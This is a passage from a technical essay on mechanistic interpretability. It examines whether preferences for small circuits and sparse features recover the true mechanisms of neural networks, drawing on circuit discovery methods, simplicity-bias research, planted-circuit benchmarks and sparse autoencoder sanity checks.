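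Different search methods also produce different results. In the larger Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy. Circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients, recovered only 2–15%.

Even with the method fixed, the result can vary with the prompts. In a second 2025 paper, Méloux and colleagues treated the search for a circuit as a statistical estimation problem. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that EAP-IG's circuits changed markedly when the prompts were merely paraphrased. Chen and colleagues got different circuits from a simpler gradient method by changing only the names in the sentences.

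Researchers can reduce the variation caused by their choice of examples. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, and *Certified Circuits* offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change slightly. Neither method breaks ties between mechanisms that fit the network equally well.

### Testing a circuit as a hypothesis

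*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) replaces raw scores with statistical tests. It's hard to tell whether a 10% loss from removing a circuit is large without something to compare it to. A test can provide that comparison, for example by checking whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing 95 of 100 random sets of the same size. The paper's tests are practical for language models because none of them requires a search through other possible circuits. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of whether they are both sufficient and necessary.

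Such tests are good at eliminating circuits. But each test checks only a single circuit, so a pass doesn't show that no other circuit would pass. For example, both {A} and {B} would pass a test of sufficiency.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds two requirements. A circuit should be consistent, with mostly the same parts appearing for each example of the task, and specific, so that unrelated tasks don't produce the same circuit. Circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs were consistent but not specific, while circuits of individual neurons were specific but not consistent. Which kind a researcher prefers will therefore depend on which requirement they care about more.

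The choice of control matters too. In Yavuz's experiment that turned "Scar" into "Simba", copying 12 random neurons instead of the selected ones never changed the answer. A stricter control, copying the selected neurons from an unrelated two-step question, typically removed 85–92% of the right answer's lead. Much of the effect therefore came from disrupting the original answer, so the random control alone would have overstated the evidence that the selected neurons carry the intermediate answer.

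### When is there only one circuit?

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, examines when a network has a single circuit to find, using small MLPs of varying design trained on logic tasks. The number of equivalent circuits rose significantly with layer width, as Méloux and colleagues had also found. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness, so building sparser networks may not help much.

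Task difficulty mattered more. On simpler tasks, networks settled into one causal pathway but had more and more redundant circuits that reproduced it. This suggests the tiny logic tasks researchers use to count explanations may exaggerate the problem, at least compared with harder tasks in networks of the same size. But language models are far wider, which makes the problem worse, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

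*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the fourth post in a series called "Which Circuit is it?", tries to choose between circuits in one tiny network that computes a logic gate. Earlier posts had found several circuits with perfect accuracy. The fourth treats the circuit as one part and everything outside it as another, then exchanges parts between a run that gives the right answer and a run on an altered input. This allows four tests:

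- Sufficiency: with the circuit from the correct run and everything else altered, does the right answer return?
- Necessity: with only the circuit altered, does the right answer disappear?
- Completeness: with everything *except* the circuit from the correct run, does the right answer fail to return?
- Independence: with everything except the circuit altered, does the right answer survive?

Several circuits scored perfectly on the first two tests, but only one scored highest on the other two, which focus on what is outside the circuit. Testing what a circuit leaves out was therefore more informative than testing the circuit itself, just as forcing A to 1 revealed the flaw in the circuit {B}.

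But the tests didn't determine how the neurons in the winning mechanism were connected. Several versions with the same neurons but different connections scored the same on every test. The post suggests that researchers may have to study the weights directly to choose between them. Researchers could also alter what one neuron sends to another without changing the neuron itself, as ACDC does, but the post doesn't include this test. The experiment used only one network and four inputs.

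### Which ties give way

More interventions can settle a tie when the rival mechanisms predict different outputs for a state that both sides accept as a fair test. Exhaustive testing can also show that there was no tie. Yavuz found that, in nine of the questions on which the models were confident, no two entirely separate groups of neurons could each change the answer, at least among the 12 neurons selected for testing.

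Often there are too many possible experiments to run. Chen and colleagues found three connections in GPT-2 that can do the Mary-and-John task on their own with 86.7% accuracy. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%, so removing connections one at a time would miss all three. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of connections, which is too many to test in practice, and any shortcut relies on a guess about which pairs are worth testing.

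Some ties remain however many experiments researchers run. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not show where in the network each variable sits, because the agreement still holds when the same network is described in different coordinates. To locate a variable, researchers need an extra requirement, such as that each variable has its own separate block of neurons.

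Non-linear maps and dormant pathways create a different kind of tie, where researchers disagree about which experiments should count. Allowing only linear maps, and only activations that occur on ordinary inputs, eliminates many rival mechanisms. Whether a mechanism that survives is more likely to be true depends on whether trained networks really work within these limits. Researchers can't use IIA to test this, because they have to choose a class of maps before they can measure IIA.

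## Do trained networks favour simple mechanisms themselves?

If training tended to produce simple mechanisms, researchers who always chose the simplest of several equally well-fitting candidates would usually be right. There is good evidence that neural networks favour simplicity in what they compute, but claims about mechanisms concern how they compute it.

### Random weights and simple functions

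Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied what a network computes when its weights are random. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so the network's function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Some functions came up repeatedly in ten billion random draws, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. A curve that closely fits the counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1 in 89, and the estimated probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

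The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues mainly used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a list contains repeated patterns, and every high-probability function scored low. Probability also went with the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, and with how rarely the output changes when an input does. A result from algorithmic information theory says what form such a bias should take:

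$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\,K(f) + b}$$

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The formula resembles the prior implied by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's score, in which every extra bit halves the odds. But it gives only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

To extend the result from random networks to trained ones, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error, is roughly equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes a similar case, and *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) lists several other papers that found a bias towards simple functions. Such a bias would help explain why networks do well on new data, since real-world data also tend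 to have simple descriptions.

### From functions to mechanisms

All these measures depend only on the list of answers, so two networks with the same list get the same score even if they compute the answers differently. The two-pathway network's output equals its input, which is about the simplest function there is, yet the network uses two paths when one would be enough. Adding a thousand neurons whose effects cancel out would not make the function more complex.

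One argument that random weights may also favour simple mechanisms is that a mechanism with fewer parts needs fewer weights to fall in the right range. Suppose each weight that a mechanism relies on has a one in ten chance of doing so, and the other weights make no difference. A mechanism that relies on five weights then has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and one that relies on eight has a probability of 1 in 100 million. If these were the only two possible mechanisms, the simpler one would be a thousand times as likely.

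But there are usually many more complicated mechanisms than simple ones. If a function had one five-weight mechanism and 10,000 different eight-weight mechanisms, the complicated ones would together be ten times as likely as the simple one. A researcher comparing the simple mechanism with one of the complicated ones would be right to prefer the simple one, but the network would most likely be running one of the other 9,999. Valle Pérez and colleagues make the same point about functions, since complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. They could measure how strong the bias towards simplicity was for functions, but their experiment doesn't measure it for mechanisms, so we have to look inside trained networks.

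### Layers that compensate for each other

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when other heads are ablated. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so a network trained with it benefits from having spares. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout.

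McGrath and colleagues gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though replacing a layer's output can also disrupt the layers after it. Later layers partly compensated for the change. When the output of attention layer 18 was replaced, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, such changes made up for about 70% of the loss.

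McGrath and colleagues remark that this protection looks like "a waste of parameters", because the model never loses a layer in ordinary use. They speculate that the protection is useful during training, because gradient descent may occasionally break parts of the network.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no other component takes over when one is removed. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score, and a second always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds. Removing the first lowers the score by 6 instead of 10, because the second also stops subtracting 4. This looks as if the second component has repaired part of the damage, even though it has not changed how it works.

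To test this, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the verdict. The team changed these neurons' activations in steps, from the normal value to the value for the opposite answer. A spare component should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, whereas one that always opposes the main neurons should weaken linearly. Of the 81 later directions, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. In GPT-2, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary-and-John task also responded linearly, and all seven were of the opposing kind.

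This is good evidence against emergency switches in the cases they tested, but they mainly studied one task and chose directions whose outputs were easy to read. They say that *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) concluded that compensation is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that as researchers removed ten heads from a Pythia model one by one, backup heads contributed more and opposing heads weakened.

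Under both explanations, the mechanism is more complicated than it apparently needs to be, because the network has either spare components it doesn't use or components that partly cancel each other on every input. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found this kind of cancellation without ablating anything. In five of seven families of language model, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If the two outputs are equally large, the later layer cancels about a fifth of the earlier one's output.

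The pattern is absent from untrained models. In one model it appeared about a fifth of the way through training and then strengthened, so it was learned. Patrawala and colleagues find it puzzling from the standpoint of efficiency, because only one layer gets to use the information before the next begins to erase it. They suggest that layers propose features and later layers reject the unsuitable ones. That might be an economical way to process text, but it isn't a mechanism with as few steps as possible. (GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show the pattern, so architecture may matter.)

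### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest comparison of two mechanisms for one function comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing parents from 15 images at a time. Each picture comes from a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Researchers can also draw each hidden neuron's activations as a picture, which shows everything the neuron does.

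In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) started with a network that had evolved to draw a skull. They converted it into standard layers without changing what it computed. Then they trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent, to draw the same skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but they are very different internally.

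In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons represent features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetrical until the output, and the hidden neurons show irregular patches that look little like a skull. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could widen the mouth or close one eye, while in the trained network it only distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it represents one regularity in several pieces, and entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

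This is a stronger test than most, because the evolved network shows that the architecture can hold an orderly mechanism. Gradient descent found a disorderly one instead. Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network would look orderly if they described its activations along other directions. They tried the directions in which the activations vary most, and they changed many weights at once in random directions, but the disorder remained.

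Still, a picture of a skull is an unusual task. The network is trained on every pixel, so a mechanism that would also work on new cases has no advantage. Kumar and colleagues wonder whether training on many skulls would lead a network to discover symmetry. They also don't blame gradient descent alone. When other researchers used evolution to reach a Picbreeder image as a fixed target, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. It may matter that Picbreeder's visitors had no fixed target and found symmetry long before anyone found the skull.

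Later papers suggest that the outcome depends on the training conditions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent produces orderly, reusable parts only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, two of whom worked on the skull experiment, added a second network to compress the first one's activations. They penalised the first network whenever the compression failed, and its hidden neurons became visibly more regular.

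They then tried the method on a transformer learning division modulo 97. With ordinary training, the transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve examples it hadn't seen. Regular patterns formed gradually in its activations between those two points. With the added penalty, the median network needed about a twelfth as many steps. Ordinary training first found a mechanism that fitted the training data but failed on other examples, and only later found a regular one thatfitted the training data equally well and also solved the unseen examples.

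### Forcing a network to be sparse

Developers can also impose simplicity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

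In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head finds the opening mark using the first neuron and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections.

Another circuit computes how many brackets should close a list. It does this by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use a similar method.

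A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of comparable ability. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of parameters fixed also made it worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

The circuits may also be less trustworthy than they look. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication that found smaller circuits on two tasks and less consistent gains on a third. The researcher then invented a nonsense task in which the model should write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to learn it. A real task, choosing between "he" and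 "she", needed about 10 nodes. On another task, the search often returned a circuit that failed on a kind of prompt the full model usually got right. The researcher attributes these problems to the search method and doesn't conclude that sparse training fails.

Small circuits in sparse models don't show that ordinary networks contain equally small ones. If training favoured few connections by itself, researchers would have less need to force weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, but that this was not true of ordinary models.

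But the 16-fold difference may partly reflect the units of measurement. If ordinary networks store features in superposition, a mechanism that involves a few features could involve many neurons and weights. Gao and colleagues tried to link sparse and ordinary models by training one alongside the other, with maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. A second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. Neurons may still be reasonable units for ordinary models, since Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

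### Short for a person, long for a network

Even if training did favour short mechanisms, they might not be the ones that seem short to researchers. A person can describe a picture of 50 identical stripes in a few words. Some neurons in Picbreeder networks compute a sine wave, so a single neuron can produce the whole pattern. Most modern networks use other kinds of neuron, such as the ReLU, whose output is flat up to a point and then rises in a straight line. A single layer of ReLUs needs a separate neuron each time the brightness switches between rising and falling, so 50 stripes take about 100 neurons.

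A computation can also be simple for a network but hard for a person to describe. For example, a neuron in one of GPT-2 small's MLPs takes a weighted sum of 768 numbers. The network does this in a single step, but a person would need to list all 768 weights to describe it exactly, and the list might mean nothing to them.

Interpretability tools can also have a built-in measure of what is short. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model whose real circuit takes several steps in sequence. A cross-layer transcoder can rewrite this circuit as a sum of one-step circuits with the same behaviour.

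The network's architecture might therefore determine which language to use when measuring description length. A mechanism would count as simple if it were easy to build from that network's neurons and attention heads. This would be less arbitrary than choosing a language for the reader's convenience, but the simplest mechanism by this standard could be very hard for people to understand.

### What training rewards

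Developers often train networks with weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. This penalty doesn't always favour mechanisms with fewer parts, although it looks like a direct preference for simple ones.

In one version of the two-pathway network, the outputs of the two paths must sum to X. Each path multiplies X by one or more learned weights. One path can produce all of X, with each of its weights equal to 1, or each path can produce half. The table gives the smallest penalty for each option.

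| Learned weights on each path | One path | Two equal paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |

With one weight per path, splitting a path of weight 1 into two of weight ½ reduces the penalty from 1 to ½² + ½² = ½. With two weights per path, the penalty is the same either way, and with three, a single path has the smaller penalty. Weight decay can therefore favour redundancy or discourage it, depending on the depth of the paths. Small weights are also not the only thing that matters, since Sheppard and colleagues cite cases in which networks learned to generalise without weight decay, even while their weights were growing.

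Training most clearly favours input-output functions with short descriptions. The evidence doesn't show a general preference for mechanisms with fewer parts or connections. The closest equivalent to Valle Pérez and colleagues' measurement would be to sample many networks that compute the same function and count how often each mechanism appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues could identify a function from its list of outputs, but to identify a network's mechanism, researchers would already have to have chosen between the mechanisms that fit it equally well.

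## Do preferences for small circuits find planted circuits?

Researchers plant a circuit by choosing an algorithm and then making a network that runs it. They can check the results of methods that search for small circuits against the planted circuit.

### From a program to a network

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Researchers write the program in RASP, which has two kinds of instruction. One changes the value at each position in a text separately, as an MLP does. The other averages values from several positions, as an attention head does.

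One of their examples, frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. On the text "x a c x" it takes two steps:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: is this token an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Step 2: average of step 1 so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr works out which values each step can take, turns the first step into an MLP and the second into an attention head, and places each step after the ones it depends on. Every variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. The finished network has four layers because attention and MLP layers must alternate. The first and last layers do nothing, so the circuit is one MLP and one attention head.

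Most weights in a compiled network are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, therefore used compiled networks as templates. For frac_prevs, they took a new network with more attention heads, assigned the first step to the MLP in the matching layer, and assigned the second to a randomly chosen head. They then trained the network by gradient descent to give the right answers. The training also required that swapping an assigned part's activation between two inputs change the output as the same swap does in the compiled network, and that swapping any other part's activation leave the output unchanged.

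Gupta and colleagues added the third demand to an older training method. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the assigned part does so, but one spare part adds x and another subtracts x. The spare parts cancel out, so the answers are right and swapping the assigned part has the right effect. But swapping just one spare part changes the output, so the third demand rules this network out. The researchers found that without this demand, parts outside the planted circuit affected the output. With it, swapping either assigned part of the frac_prevs network always changed the output, and swapping any other part changed it at most 9% of the time.

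### When the planted circuit fails the test

Gupta and colleagues also ran the usual faithfulness test, replacing everything outside the planted circuit with its average activation. For frac_prevs, the circuit's output was never within 0.05 of the correct fraction. It was within 0.1 in 29% of cases and within 0.25 in 84%, a wide margin for a number between 0 and 1. The circuits for 14 classification tasks did better, with accuracies from 63% to 100%.

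They attribute such drops to the test, because replacing many activations at once can push a network into states it never normally reaches. But the training may also be responsible. It swapped only one spare part at a time, so the third demand may not have ruled out two spare parts that cover for each other, like A and B in the two-pathway network. When training 69 later networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped a random half of the spare parts together to discourage this kind of backup. But they compared the circuit discovery methods on 16 earlier networks, trained without that change.

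This makes a preference harder to validate, because the true circuit has to be among the candidates that pass. If researchers used this faithfulness test on frac_prevs, they would discard the planted circuit before considering its size. Other networks would be more suitable, such as one that detects spam by looking for keywords, where the planted circuit gets every answer right on its own.

### How the search methods scored

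Gupta and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the planted circuit above a randomly chosen connection from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

ACDC, which deletes connections that make little difference, did best. EAP-IG, which estimates importance from gradients, was statistically indistinguishable from it (p ≈ 0.10). A version of subnetwork probing that learns which connections to keep, with a penalty for each one kept, was close behind. The version of subnetwork probing that keeps or drops whole nodes did clearly worse, and plain EAP, a cruder gradient estimate, came last. A random pick from ACDC's 16 scores is higher than a random pick from plain EAP's about 91% of the time.

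The way Gupta and colleagues planted the circuits may have affected this ranking. Gradients in their networks were very small, perhaps because they had trained the networks until they performed perfectly, and small gradients put some of the methods at a disadvantage. On a network that checks whether words have an odd or even number of letters, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and the researchers don't know why.

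*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes one network with a planted circuit for the Mary-and-John task. Ordinary models have no known correct circuit, so for them *MIB* measures how far a method's circuits fall short of or overshoot the full model's behaviour, averaged over circuit sizes from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. A method scores well if even its small circuits match the model's behaviour. The table compares some of the methods' scores on this measure with their scores on the planted circuit.

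| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | Average gap, GPT-2 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing activations with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP, swapping activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, applied to inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping each connection and measuring the effect | 0.28 | 0.02 |

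Swapping each connection directly (bottom row) gives the exact quantity that EAP estimates. It produced the most faithful circuits on GPT-2 but, oddly, ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time can miss their combined effects. By contrast, EAP with averages had the second-best AUROC in the table but a large gap on GPT-2.

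I would not conclude much from either comparison. The two columns come from different networks, and a random ranking scored 0.44 instead of 0.5, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths could be noise. Still, the mismatch is a reason to report both scores for the same planted network, which would show whether methods that find small, faithful circuits also find the right connections. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on this benchmark. Combining several methods did particularly well, as did dropping parts whose contributions were unstable. The organisers scored circuits by their faithfulness across sizes, not against a known circuit, so these strategies may or may not be good at finding planted circuits.

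### Ranking connections and choosing a circuit

All of these scores are for whole methods, each of which combines a way of measuring importance, a search and a preference for small circuits. A good score doesn't show which of the three produced it.

AUROC is especially uninformative about the preference for small circuits. In ACDC, the threshold τ determines how small the circuit is, and Gupta and colleagues calculated AUROC by varying τ across many values. The score therefore depends on the order in which connections are removed, not on which τ a researcher would choose.

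Suppose a network has ten connections, three of them planted, and a method ranks the planted ones first, second and fifth. There are 21 ways to pair a planted connection with an unplanted one, and the method ranks the planted one higher in 19 of them, so its AUROC is 0.90. Now suppose a researcher adds connections in this order and reports the first circuit that passes a faithfulness test. If the top two are enough to pass, the circuit lacks a planted connection. If passing requires all three planted connections, the circuit has five connections, and two are wrong. In both cases, the researcher fails to report the planted circuit even though the method's AUROC is high.

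Neither benchmark reports how often the smallest circuit that passes a test is the planted one, or whether choosing it works better than choosing at random. But Gupta and colleagues have published their networks with labels for the planted connections, so others could check.

### Few, simple components as the objective

Parameter decomposition is a newer approach in which the preference is explicit. It splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for simple components, each spanning few layers and few directions, and want the network to need as few of them as possible for each input. They justify this by appeal to description length, and argue that such components, if found, could fairly be called the network's mechanisms.

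Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), estimates how much each component matters for an input and keeps only the top k. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the fixed k with a prediction. Their method, SPD, gives each component c an importance g_c between 0 and 1, then multiplies the component by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

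where r_c is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 stays intact, and one with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training tries to keep the output the same whatever the random numbers are, while also minimising

$$\beta \sum_c |g_c|^p$$

where p is a positive constant. This pushes each importance as low as the output allows. The coefficient β sets the strength of the preference for few components, much as τ does in ACDC.

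The first test was a network that squeezes five features into two dimensions. Its weight matrix has a column for each feature, and the expected answer is one component per column. APD's components pointed in almost exactly the right directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too short. SPD's components pointed in the right directions and were within 1% of the right length. Bushnaq and colleagues then added a layer that passes the two dimensions on unchanged. APD failed on this network, while SPD found the five columns and two more components that make up the new layer.

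Another network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. For the weights leading into the neurons, APD and SPD both found 100 components, one per function. For the weights leading out, APD again found roughly one per function, which Braun and colleagues accepted. SPD instead found 50 small pieces that are active together on every input, which Bushnaq and colleagues count as a single large component. They now think APD's answer was wrong and blame a poor choice of k. Their reasons include SPD's closer match to the original computations, but they also say they were originally unsure which answer was true.

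With a planted mechanism, that uncertainty could not have arisen. Here, ordinary training produced the network, and the researchers worked out afterwards what its mechanisms ought to be. Even for the five-feature network, the expected answer came partly from the preference under test. Braun and colleagues argued that the columns are good candidates for the true mechanisms because they add up to the weights, few are in use at once, and each is simple. A method that optimises for the same properties should find them if the optimisation works. (They also tried APD on a network that they had written by hand, which is closer to planting.)

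Both methods depended on their settings, although SPD was less fragile. APD often needed extensive tuning, and some of its components mixed two functions. SPD's results on networks with two or three hidden layers varied with the random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues also varied β on the 100-function network, which comes closer to isolating the preference than anything in the two benchmarks. When β was too small, many components were active for a single function. At a middle value, the incoming weights had one component per function and the outgoing weights had the single large component. When β was too large, the outgoing weights split into about one component per function, much like the APD answer the researchers had rejected.

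A stronger preference for few components did not always give a better answer. Researchers get some warning when β is too large, because the components then reproduce the network's output badly. A β that is too small is harder to recognise. Bushnaq and colleagues call the resulting decomposition poor because it isn't minimal, but that reason only convinces someone who already prefers few components.

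Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have since decomposed a language model with 67 million parameters. They search for the combination of supposedly unimportant components whose removal does the most damage, rather than relying on random ablations. In the two-pathway network, this would immediately show that A and B can't both be unimportant, but a decomposition that treated only one of them as important would still pass. The language model has no known true mechanisms to check the decomposition against, and they remark in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

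### How natural are planted networks?

A method could do well on planted circuits because they are artificially easy to find. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the frac_prevs task by comparing their network and a compiled one with a network that had learned the task through ordinary training. In one MLP layer, the KL divergence between their network's weight distribution and the ordinary network's was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the compiled network.

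This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since shuffling a network's weights would ruin it without changing their distribution. A better comparison is how the networks respond to circuit discovery. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC with different thresholds, ablated everything it rejected and recorded the accuracy. Across five tasks, the accuracies for their networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for compiled ones. Circuits in their networks were also usually harder for ACDC to identify than circuits in compiled ones.

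Important differences remain. Each network performs a single task, and Gupta and colleagues say that their networks have too few features to show superposition. Lindner and colleagues can force some superposition by compressing a compiled network into fewer dimensions, but parts of the network that were entirely zero stay zero. Gupta and colleagues see their benchmark mainly as a minimum standard, so failing it is stronger evidence about a method than passing it. They reason that a method that fails on such small networks is unlikely to give faithful circuits for a large one.

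### Small by design

These tests would favour a preference for small circuits even if the weights were more realistic. Tracr's designers would ideally have it arrange a program's steps in layers so that the network is as small as possible, but they settle for an approximation. The programs usually have no redundant steps either, because there is little reason to include any, whether a person writes them or GPT-4 does, as it did for some of the programs used by Gupta and colleagues.

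For example, Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit that Wang and colleagues found. It has three steps. The first finds the repeated name, the second passes this information on, and the third raises the score of the other names. The planted version has no backup heads, and the training discourages parts outside the circuit from contributing.

The resulting network behaves quite differently from GPT-2 small. Swapping any single part of the planted circuit changed the answer at least 48% of the time, and swapping a part outside it almost never did. In GPT-2 small, swapping a part of the published circuit changed the answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for most other parts. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the GPT-2 circuit may be more spread out or more redundant. In such a network, it is much less clear where a search for the smallest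 circuit should stop.

The training method doesn't require planted circuits to be minimal. Researchers could use the two-pathway network as the template, assign A and B to separate attention heads, and train until swapping each head has the effect the template specifies. The right answer would be {A, B}, and a method that returned only one head would be wrong. Researchers could plant both redundant and minimal circuits and measure how often the smallest passing circuit is the true one in each case. To apply the result to trained networks, they would also need to estimate how common redundancy is in those networks.

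## Do sparse dictionaries recover planted features?

Planting features is easier than planting circuits, because it doesn't require a network. Researchers choose a set of directions. For each example, they add together a few of these directions, picked at random, and use the sum in place of a network's activations. They then train an SAE on the sums and check whether its dictionary contains the directions they chose.

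### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 random directions as features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active in each example. They matched each SAE to the data by giving it a dictionary of 3,200 entries and a target L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if some entry's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

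They compared four designs that enforce sparsity in different ways. TopK keeps the 20 strongest entries on every input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the strongest entries across a batch of inputs, with an average of 20 per input, so a single input can have more or fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry and sets the entry to zero below it. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first entries have to reconstruct the input reasonably well without the others.

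| Design | Recovered, equally common features | Recovered, unequally common features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered 3 of them. Yet it explained about 67% of the variance in the data, as did JumpReLU and Matryoshka. On real activations, researchers might have taken that for success.

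Korznikov and colleagues think TopK did better because its strict limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. Yet the number of active features varied between examples, and only about 9% of examples would have had exactly the 20 that TopK imposes. BatchTopK failed even though it requires only that the average be 20, which was correct.

Features in real networks differ greatly in how often they occur. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features were present in about 6% of examples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. They probably missed the rest because an SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, and learning rarer features improves the reconstruction very little, even if a researcher would care about those features most.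 The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%.

### Did the preference fail, or the training?

The data contained no noise, so the planted directions could reconstruct every example exactly, with an average of 20 active. BatchTopK's dictionary had the same L0 and missed a third of the variance. Anyone who could compare the two dictionaries would choose the planted one on reconstruction alone, without needing a preference to break a tie. The problem was that training didn't find it. (Part of the fault may lie with the encoder, which has to work out the strength of every entry in a single step.)

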